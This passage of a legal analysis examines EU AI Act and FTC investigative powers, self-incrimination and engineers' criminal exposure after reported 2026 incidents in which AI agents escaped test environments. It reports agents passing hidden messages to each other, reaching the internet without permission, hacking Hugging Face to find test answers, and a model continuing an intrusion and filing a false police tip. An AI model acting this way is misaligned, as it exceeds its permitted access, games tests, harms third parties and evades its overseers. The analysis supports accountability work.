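If a developer's answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of member states. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the EU's panel of independent scientists. It does not then have to show that the developer's answers were inadequate.

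Article 92 mentions only programming interfaces, source code and other "appropriate technical means". The Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) goes much further. It lets the Commission demand the model's weights, access to the computers that run it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test. An evaluator could, for example, pause an agent halfway through a task, change its instructions and see what it does. The Commission can also demand every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The access must be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation, and the developer must not impose limits that materially impede it.

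The Commission can make the developer switch off logs of what the evaluators do, as far as necessary to keep the evaluation sound and confidential. This is sensible, because a developer that saw the test questions could train its model to pass. But it leaves the developer without its own record if an evaluator mishandles the weights. The Commission could reduce that risk by keeping a log itself and showing it to the developer afterwards.

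Outside experts can do the testing on the Commission's behalf. The Commission has to consider their ties to developers, including any contracts from at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object that an expert is not independent or qualified, but it does not choose the expert, whereas in Illinois it would choose its auditor. There is also much less doubt than in America that such an expert acts for the state.

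### Orders and emergency measures

Article 93 lets the Commission tell a developer to comply with its basic duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can require measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a serious and substantiated concern. Documents alone cannot justify such measures, so the Commission has a strong reason to build its own testing capacity. A developer can also offer a commitment to reduce the risk, which the Commission can make binding and then take no further action.

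The implementing regulation adds an emergency power to keep a model off the market before formal proceedings open. The Commission can use it if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. Developers may challenge this power because the Act's articles on model enforcement do not expressly mention interim measures, and an implementing regulation is only supposed to fill in details. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model.

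EU competition law expressly provides for interim measures, but Mondaq's *AI Tools Under The Antitrust Spotlight* reports that the Commission had imposed them in only one case under the current rules by December 2025. If the Commission is as cautious with AI, developers will rarely face the emergency power.

### Fines and the right to reply

Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This ceiling is the same for breaking a safety duty, ignoring an order, giving a misleading answer or refusing access to a model. In competition law, the ceiling is 1% of turnover for a misleading answer but 10% for the infringement itself. An AI developer therefore has less reason than a company in a competition case to hide a violation by obstructing the Commission, although the Commission must set each fine in proportion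 to the conduct.

The developer must have acted intentionally or negligently. That could matter if the American government forbade a company to share a model with Europe, since the company could argue that it had no choice. This has nearly happened already. It took the EU months to test Mythos because of American export controls, and an EU official admitted that the problem could recur, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

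Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes. Article 94 of the AI Act also gives developers the procedural rights in an EU product safety regulation, which requires authorities to give reasons for their decisions and normally to hear the company first. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

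The developer can see the Commission's file only after it receives the preliminary findings. It gets the documents that the findings mention, with other people's secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the rest of the evidence unredacted, but they cannot share it with the company. This protects the secrets of other developers and of witnesses, but the developer's engineers, who are best able to spot a mistake in a technical document, may never read it in full.

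The Commission has five years from the violation to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting any time the case spends in court.

### Searches and interviews

In competition cases the Commission can search a company's offices, ask staff there to explain documents, and interview anyone who agrees. Articles 91 to 93 give it none of these powers over AI models. It cannot require attendance at an interview about a model, so an engineer can refuse without relying on a privilege.

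In July, AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the Commission reserved the right to interview AI companies' staff. That fits a separate power added to the Act the same month by the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). This power covers most AI systems that a developer builds on its own model, which would normally include ChatGPT and Claude. The AI Office can enter the company's premises, copy records, seal rooms and ask staff for oral or written explanations. It must first get a judge's approval if national law requires it. The office can also order the company to preserve data.

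The company can face a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover if it does not provide correct and complete explanations during an inspection. The penalty falls on the company, but the company may then pressure the engineer.

This power would be of limited use if a model escaped from a test in California, because it covers only premises in the EU. The inspection must also concern the AI system and the rules that apply to it, and the Act's main rules for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027. It is unclear whether the Commission could use findings from a chatbot inspection in a case about the underlying model. The regulation requires only that the AI Office use the information for the purposes of the AI Act, which covers both systems and models.

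That restriction could help an engineer whose explanation might interest a national prosecutor, since a prosecution for hacking is not one of the Act's purposes. But it does not clearly bar a prosecutor from using evidence found by following up her explanation.

None of these rules mentions silence or self-incrimination, whereas the main EU regulation on competition investigations states the *Orkem* rule in a recital (an explanatory passage). The omission probably makes little difference for AI, because the Court of Justice created that rule without any such text, and the July regulation requires the AI Office to respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, on which the court relied in *DB v Consob*. A sentence telling inspectors to warn staff of their rights would still have been useful.

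### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed to Euractiv that week that the Commission had used its powers for the first time, as reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In one set of requests, the AI Office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor the use of their models. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

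*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. This was relevant because agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organizations' systems during tests that summer. Both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before announcing them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. They later handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, which became public in October.

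The Commission asked for more information in November. It had sent each company two requests by the time it received their replies on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or possibly January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. As of December 5, it had not announced proceedings against either company or fined them. Opening proceedings would be a step toward a fine but would not expand the Commission's investigative powers, all of which it can already use.

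The AI Office may struggle to go much further. It has about 125 staff, which Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who led its negotiations on the AI Act, considers far too few. In an open letter, three campaign groups point out that the most demanding duties rest on what developers say about themselves, and urge the EU to develop ways to check claims about computing use and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

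### What the companies had to answer

The Commission's November questions were mostly factual, as Uuk describes them. It asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Under *Orkem*, the companies had to answer questions like these.

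The wording of a question could still matter. "How many times did a model enter an outside computer without permission?" is a factual question. "How many serious incidents did you have?" is more doubtful, because "serious incident" is a legal category and developers must report such incidents. If a company had reported none, naming one would come close to admitting a violation. It could instead describe each event and let the Commission decide whether it was a serious incident.

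Similarly, a developer asked about changes must probably list its new safeguards and the dates it introduced them. It does not have to say that the old safeguards were inadequate, though the Commission can compare them with the new ones and draw its own conclusion.

A request for any risk assessment that a developer made before a test is a harder case. The developer must hand over the document if it exists, but saying that it doesn't exist comes close to confessing that the developer never assessed the risk. The courts would probably still require an answer, because whether a document exists is a question of fact, and the Commission would have to prove separately that the Act required such a document for that test.

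Testing the model largely avoids these problems, because evaluators give the model a task and record what it does, and nobody at the company has to state or admit anything. The model also exists independently of the developer's will, so even an individual developer, who has a stronger right to silence than a company, would find it hard to use that right to refuse access. She could still object that the Commission had asked for more access than its evaluation needed.

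Evaluators can test whether a model is able to escape from a similar environment today, but a test cannot show who ignored an alert in July. The developer may also have changed or retired the model before the test, and the rules on models do not expressly let the Commission order the developer to preserve the old version. If the evaluators need an engineer to explain a strange result, they have to ask her, and she has no duty under these rules to answer.

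### Whether the Act covers models still in testing

The companies' best defence may be that the AI Act did not apply to their tests. The Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. Some lawyers therefore think incidents during testing are outside the Commission's powers. Benifei and three other members of the European Parliament also read the Act this way, and complain that it leaves Europeans unprotected.

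The Commission disagrees. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said that it would not apply the rules during testing, but that they apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official gave the break-in at Hugging Face as an example.

This policy is reasonable, but the text offers little support for it. The exclusion depends on whether the developer has released the model, and an escape is not a release. An agent that breaks into a company affects the market, but nobody has supplied it to customers there. The Commission can reply that a law meant to prevent loss of control would be nearly pointless if it did not apply when a developer lost control. EU judges consider a law's purpose, but they may hesitate to put it above clear wording when the result is a large fine.

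The Commission has other arguments that fit the text better. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission can argue that these tests met that description because the agents reached real networks. The developers can answer that they meant to test the models in isolation, and that "real-world conditions" refers to a planned trial outside the laboratory rather than an accident.

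The Commission's position is much stronger if Europeans could already use the model, because the exclusion covers only testing before release. The Commission therefore first needs to establish which version of which model ran in each test. The companies have to disclose this because it is a plain fact, but they might still argue that a modified version under test was a new model.

Internal use may also bring a model under the Act. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model also counts as being on the market if its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Purely internal uses are exempt, except for models with systemic risk. A powerful unreleased model that a developer's staff in Dublin use in their daily work might therefore fall under the Act. A test in San Francisco probably would not, since putting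 a system into service means supplying it for use in the EU.

Bloomberg's sources also described a theory that the incidents showed a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 partly supports this theory, since it requires developers of the most capable models to assess the risks of developing them as well as of using them. A developer could argue that even this duty begins only when the model reaches the market. But after releasing the model, it would struggle to explain why its risk assessment left out an escape that happened during development.

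No court has ruled on any of this. The dispute also involves Google, which announced in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). OpenAI and Anthropic could have challenged the Commission's requests by arguing that the Act did not cover their tests. They answered instead, which keeps relations friendly, and they can still raise that argument against a fine.

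### What counts as a serious incident

Even if the Act applies, an escape is not necessarily something a developer has to report. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
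- serious harm to property or the environment.

A break-in at a technology company does not clearly fit the definition. If the company restored its systems within days, the disruption was not irreversible, even if the company counts as critical infrastructure. The Commission could argue that the stolen data and cleanup costs amount to serious harm to property, but the definition does not specify whether property includes data.

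Fundamental rights may offer a better argument, because EU law counts the protection of personal data among them. A developer might have to report an agent that copied a list of customers but not one that copied only source code, although the second escape could be just as dangerous. An escape that was stopped before it did any harm would probably fall outside the definition, so the AI Office would not receive the kind of near-miss reports that aviation regulators have found so useful. The FRONTIER Act's broader definition would cover such an escape.

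OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the incidents they announced in July, so it would be hard to accuse them of hiding those. The Commission's question about how many incidents there were is a greater risk to them. If their answers include escapes they had not mentioned, whether that was illegal will depend on the definition.

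## American demands on OpenAI and Anthropic after the 2026 incidents

When OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by their models in the summer of 2026, no American AI law gave federal officials the power to question the companies about them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, instead used a general investigative power that Congress gave it in 1980.

### How the models reached outside systems

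OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It gave them fewer safeguards than the public versions and no direct internet access, though they could install software through an internal server. During training in May, agents had already found ways to use that server to leave each other messages and reach the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In July, agents stuck on difficult test problems searched for the answers online and broke into Hugging Face's systems to find them. OpenAI said that "no human directed" these actions.

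An internal team at OpenAI noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related server failure in early July did not know about the agents' message board. The company traced the break-in to its own models on July 20 and announced it the next day.

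Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April. It had told its model Claude that the tests had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing company, had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude entered the systems of three organizations, mostly treating them as part of the exercise. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database of real records and continued its attack after recognizing that the target was real. Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts and raised the count to four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

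On October 9 Anthropic disclosed further incidents that it considered less serious. Claude had submitted forms on real websites, including a false tip to the Philadelphia police about a homicide.

### The FTC's investigation

The FTC opened its investigation in the summer and confirmed it on September 30, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. On October 14 it sent each company a civil investigative demand, a court-enforceable order to produce documents, written answers or testimony. Each demand was more than 50 pages long, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*. The FTC asked for documents about the incidents, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies.

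The marketing materials matter because the FTC Act prohibits deceptive and unfair business practices but does not require AI models to be safe. A developer might have deceived customers if it advertised careful testing that it did not do. To prove that a practice was unfair, the FTC would have to show that it caused or was likely to cause consumers substantial harm, that they could not reasonably avoid the harm, and that the practice's benefits did not outweigh it. That would be difficult if the only victims were technology companies that quickly repaired their systems, but easier if a model had copied their customers' data.

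On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). People at other AI companies received similar demands, according to Asianet Newsable, but the FTC did not name the companies. *US FTC demands testimony from Anthropic executives* (UA.News) reported that the FTC had not confirmed whether OpenAI's executives were among the recipients. Anthropic disclosed the investigation to investors in its stock market listing documents. By early December the FTC had not announced a case against either company.

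The FTC also plans to send demands to outside organizations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. METR would be an obvious choice because it published a 91-page analysis of the OpenAI incident with Redwood Research. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so the June alert fell outside their review. The FTC can ask about any period relevant to its investigation.

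The investigation could also lead to audits. When the FTC settles a case about poor data security, it often requires the company to pay for an outside assessment every two years for 20 years. A similar settlement with an AI developer would impose regular outside reviews without a new law from Congress, though only on that developer.

### How a civil investigative demand works

Under section 20 of the FTC Act, the commissioners first pass a resolution authorizing demands on a subject, and one of them must then sign each demand. In November 2023 the FTC voted 3–0 for a ten-year resolution covering products and services that use AI, so it may not have needed a new one after the incidents. Each demand must describe the conduct under investigation and the law it may violate. The FTC can send a demand to anyone who may have relevant information, including a former employee or a nonprofit. Section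 20 does not let the FTC enter offices or run its own tests on a model.

A recipient who objects must first discuss the problem with FTC staff, who often agree to narrow the demand. The recipient can then petition the commissioners to quash or limit the demand, within 20 days of receiving it or by its due date, whichever comes first. The commissioners rarely grant these petitions. They normally publish them, which discourages companies that want to keep an investigation quiet from filing. While a petition is pending, the recipient does not have to comply with the disputed parts of the demand.

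The FTC cannot punish anyone for ignoring a demand. It has to ask a federal judge to enforce it, and the judge applies the lenient *Morton Salt* test. A person who disobeys the judge's order can be held in contempt.

The FTC must generally keep the material it collects confidential, and the public cannot get it under the federal records law. But the FTC can share it with federal and state law enforcement agencies that agree to keep it confidential and use it only for official purposes. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws in October. They could ask the FTC for OpenAI's documents. The FTC cannot bring criminal charges itself, but it can send evidence of a crime to the Justice Department, so prosecutors may read what an engineer tells the FTC.

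### An invented case

The people and companies in this example are invented. Dana is an engineer at Larkfield, a frontier developer in San Francisco. While setting up a hacking test for a new model, she copies an old settings file, accidentally leaving the test connected to the internet. The model enters a payroll company's server and copies its customers' records. At 11 p.m. Dana receives an alert about unusual network traffic. She thinks it is a false alarm and lets the test run until morning, then writes about it in a notebook at home.

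Her colleague Tom approved the settings without noticing the mistake, and he later leaves Larkfield. A nonprofit evaluator reviews the incident at Larkfield's request and interviews Dana. Larkfield has advertised that it tests dangerous models only in sealed environments. The FTC suspects that this claim was deceptive and sends demands to everyone involved.

### The company's logs and written answers

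Neither Larkfield nor Dana can use the privilege against self-incrimination to withhold the test logs, because they are company records. Larkfield can object that the FTC has asked for too much, since the logs cover months of unrelated tests and contain the stolen payroll records. FTC staff would probably accept the logs for the relevant week with personal details removed. If its lawyers had written an analysis of the logs, Larkfield could withhold the analysis but not the logs.

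The FTC also asks Larkfield who received the alert and why the test continued, and Larkfield must answer in writing under oath. Dana can refuse to help if her account might incriminate her, but under *Kordel* the company then has to appoint someone else to find the answers. That person can learn from the logs that Dana received the alert at 11 p.m. Only Dana knows why she let the test continue, so Larkfield may have to say that it could not find out why.

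If Larkfield got her explanation by threatening to dismiss her, prosecutors could use it against her unless the government was responsible for the threat.

### The engineer's notes and testimony

Whether Dana can withhold her notebook depends first on whether it belongs to her or to Larkfield. A judge would consider what she used it for, where she kept it and whether Larkfield expected her to keep one. If she planned tests in it, it may be a company record that she has to hand over. If it is a diary, it belongs to her, and the privilege covers what she would admit by producing it, but not its contents.

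Dana therefore has a good reason to refuse if the FTC asks for "all notes about the test" without knowing about the notebook. Her position is much weaker if Tom has already told the FTC that she showed him the relevant page. The FTC could seek immunity for her act of producing the notebook, but under *Hubbell*, prosecutors might then be unable to use its contents. If prosecutors had probable cause to suspect a crime, they could ask a judge for a search warrant instead.

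**Testimony.** Dana must attend her interview, with a lawyer if she wants one, and claim the privilege separately for each question. She could hardly refuse to give her job title, but she could probably refuse to say whether she read the alert, because the answer might help prove she knew what the model was doing.

The FTC might then want to give her immunity, since its case is against Larkfield, but the Justice Department would have to agree. If she stays silent, the FTC could ask a judge to hold her silence against Larkfield, as in *Brink's*, as long as it has other evidence.

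### The former employee and the outside evaluator

**Former employee's testimony.** Tom must also attend. Unlike the assessors in the FRONTIER Act, the FTC can summon him directly even though he has left Larkfield. His confidentiality agreement does not excuse him, and he cannot refuse to answer to protect Dana. He can claim the privilege for himself, but his claim is weaker than hers because he only overlooked a mistake and never saw the alert. If a judge rejects his claim and he still refuses to answer, he could be held in contempt.

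Larkfield can object if the FTC asks Tom what he told Larkfield's lawyers in confidence. It can also pay for Tom's lawyer, but paying Tom to conceal the facts would be a crime.

The outside evaluator cannot claim the privilege against self-incrimination either, and American law has no general privilege for researchers' files. The evaluator's contract may require it to tell Larkfield about the demand, which would let Larkfield seek protection for its trade secrets. If Larkfield's lawyers hired the evaluator to help them give legal advice, attorney-client privilege might cover some of the files. The evaluator must produce any files that privilege doesn't cover, and the FTC can go to court if it refuses.

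The most damaging file for Dana may be the evaluator's notes of her interview. She spoke voluntarily, so the privilege does not stop prosecutors from using what she said. Evaluators should warn people about this before interviewing them, even though some will then say less.

Evaluators sometimes also build the test environment, as Irregular did for Anthropic. An evaluator's employee who misconfigured one would have the same personal privilege as Dana. Foreign governments also run tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported in August that Claude had taken unauthorized actions during a test in which it was deliberately given internet access. The FTC probably could not force the institute, a British government body, to hand over its files.

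### How real the criminal risk is

Dana has probably not committed computer intrusion. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission. Some of its offences cover reckless or even accidental damage, but the defendant must still have intended the access or the harm. Dana intended to test a model on fictional targets, and prosecutors cannot treat the model's apparent intentions as hers.

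Her position would be worse if she had realized that the model was inside a real company's server. Even then, failing to stop it might not be a crime. But if she had restarted the test or given the model more time to finish, prosecutors could argue that she intended the break-in. They could also argue that she deliberately avoided checking something she strongly suspected. She can therefore reasonably refuse to discuss the alert, even though a conviction is unlikely.

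Neither company's account of the real incidents suggests that an employee intended a break-in. OpenAI's June alert was about agents moving through its own network, roughly two weeks before they entered Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection. But the companies wrote these accounts themselves, so investigators have good reason to check them against staff messages.

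The White House took a harsher view of the incidents Anthropic disclosed in October, calling them "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems" (Ghaffary, *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*). But criminal fraud requires a person who intended to deceive. Anthropic had not told Claude to send the police a false tip, though it had not forbidden Claude to submit forms either (Search Engine Journal, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

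Covering up an incident is much more likely to lead to prison. Knowingly telling a federal agency something false about an important matter can bring up to five years, even if the person is not under oath. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation can bring up to 20 years. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the original incident was a crime.

Joe Sullivan, Uber's head of security, testified to the FTC in November 2016 about the company's data security. Ten days later he heard that hackers had stolen data on about 57 million users and drivers. Uber paid the hackers $100,000, had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data, and did not tell the FTC for about a year. In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony, and a judge sentenced him to three years' probation. The Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions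 in *United States v. Sullivan* (2025).

The charge of concealing a felony depended on the hackers having committed a crime. If a model broke into a company and no person committed a crime, that charge would probably fail, but an employee who hid the break-in from the FTC could still be charged with obstruction. Dana would therefore risk much more by deleting the alert, or by telling the FTC she never saw it, than by admitting a mistake.

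### The same interview in Britain and the EU

Suppose instead that Dana works in Larkfield's London office and the payroll company is British. If Britain's data protection regulator summoned her, she could refuse to say whether she saw the alert as long as her answer would expose her to prosecution for hacking. But British hacking law also generally requires her to have known that the access was unauthorized, so the regulator might argue she faced no real risk.

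A separate data protection offence covers people who recklessly obtain personal data without permission. Prosecutors would have to show that Dana, and not just the model, had obtained the payroll records. If she were convicted, a court could only fine her. The risk of this charge would not excuse her from answering, but prosecutors could use her answer to prove the offence only in limited circumstances. She is therefore more likely to have to answer if a hacking charge is unlikely.

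EU rules would give her more protection in Larkfield's Dublin office. The European Commission could not summon her about the model and would have to ask Larkfield when the alert arrived and who received it. If inspectors examining one of Larkfield's AI products questioned her there, she could rely on *DB v Consob* to withhold any answer that might incriminate her.

The British interview could make an American prosecution harder. Suppose Dana told the regulator, under threat of a fine, that she had guessed the model was on the open internet. If the regulator sent the transcript to the FTC, the FTC's staff might use it to prepare questions for Tom and then pass his testimony to the Justice Department. Under *Allen*, prosecutors in New York would have to prove that Tom's evidence did not come from Dana's compelled answers. That would be difficult if he had read her transcript or if the FTC's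 questions had followed it closely.

Prosecutors could argue that Britain had not compelled Dana, because she could have refused to answer questions about hacking. She could reply that the regulator had insisted on an answer. To avoid this dispute, American investigators would want to copy the logs and interview Tom before anyone in London questioned her, which could happen the next day in an urgent case.

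American immunity would not protect Dana in Britain, because it does not bind prosecutors there. If the FTC made her testify under immunity, British prosecutors might try to use her answers in London, and she could only ask the judge to exclude them as unfair.

The Commission's questions to Larkfield would cause fewer difficulties, because American prosecutors could use the company's answers against the company. But if Larkfield had obtained the facts from Dana by threatening, at a government's request, to dismiss her, she could argue that the company's answers contained her own compelled testimony.
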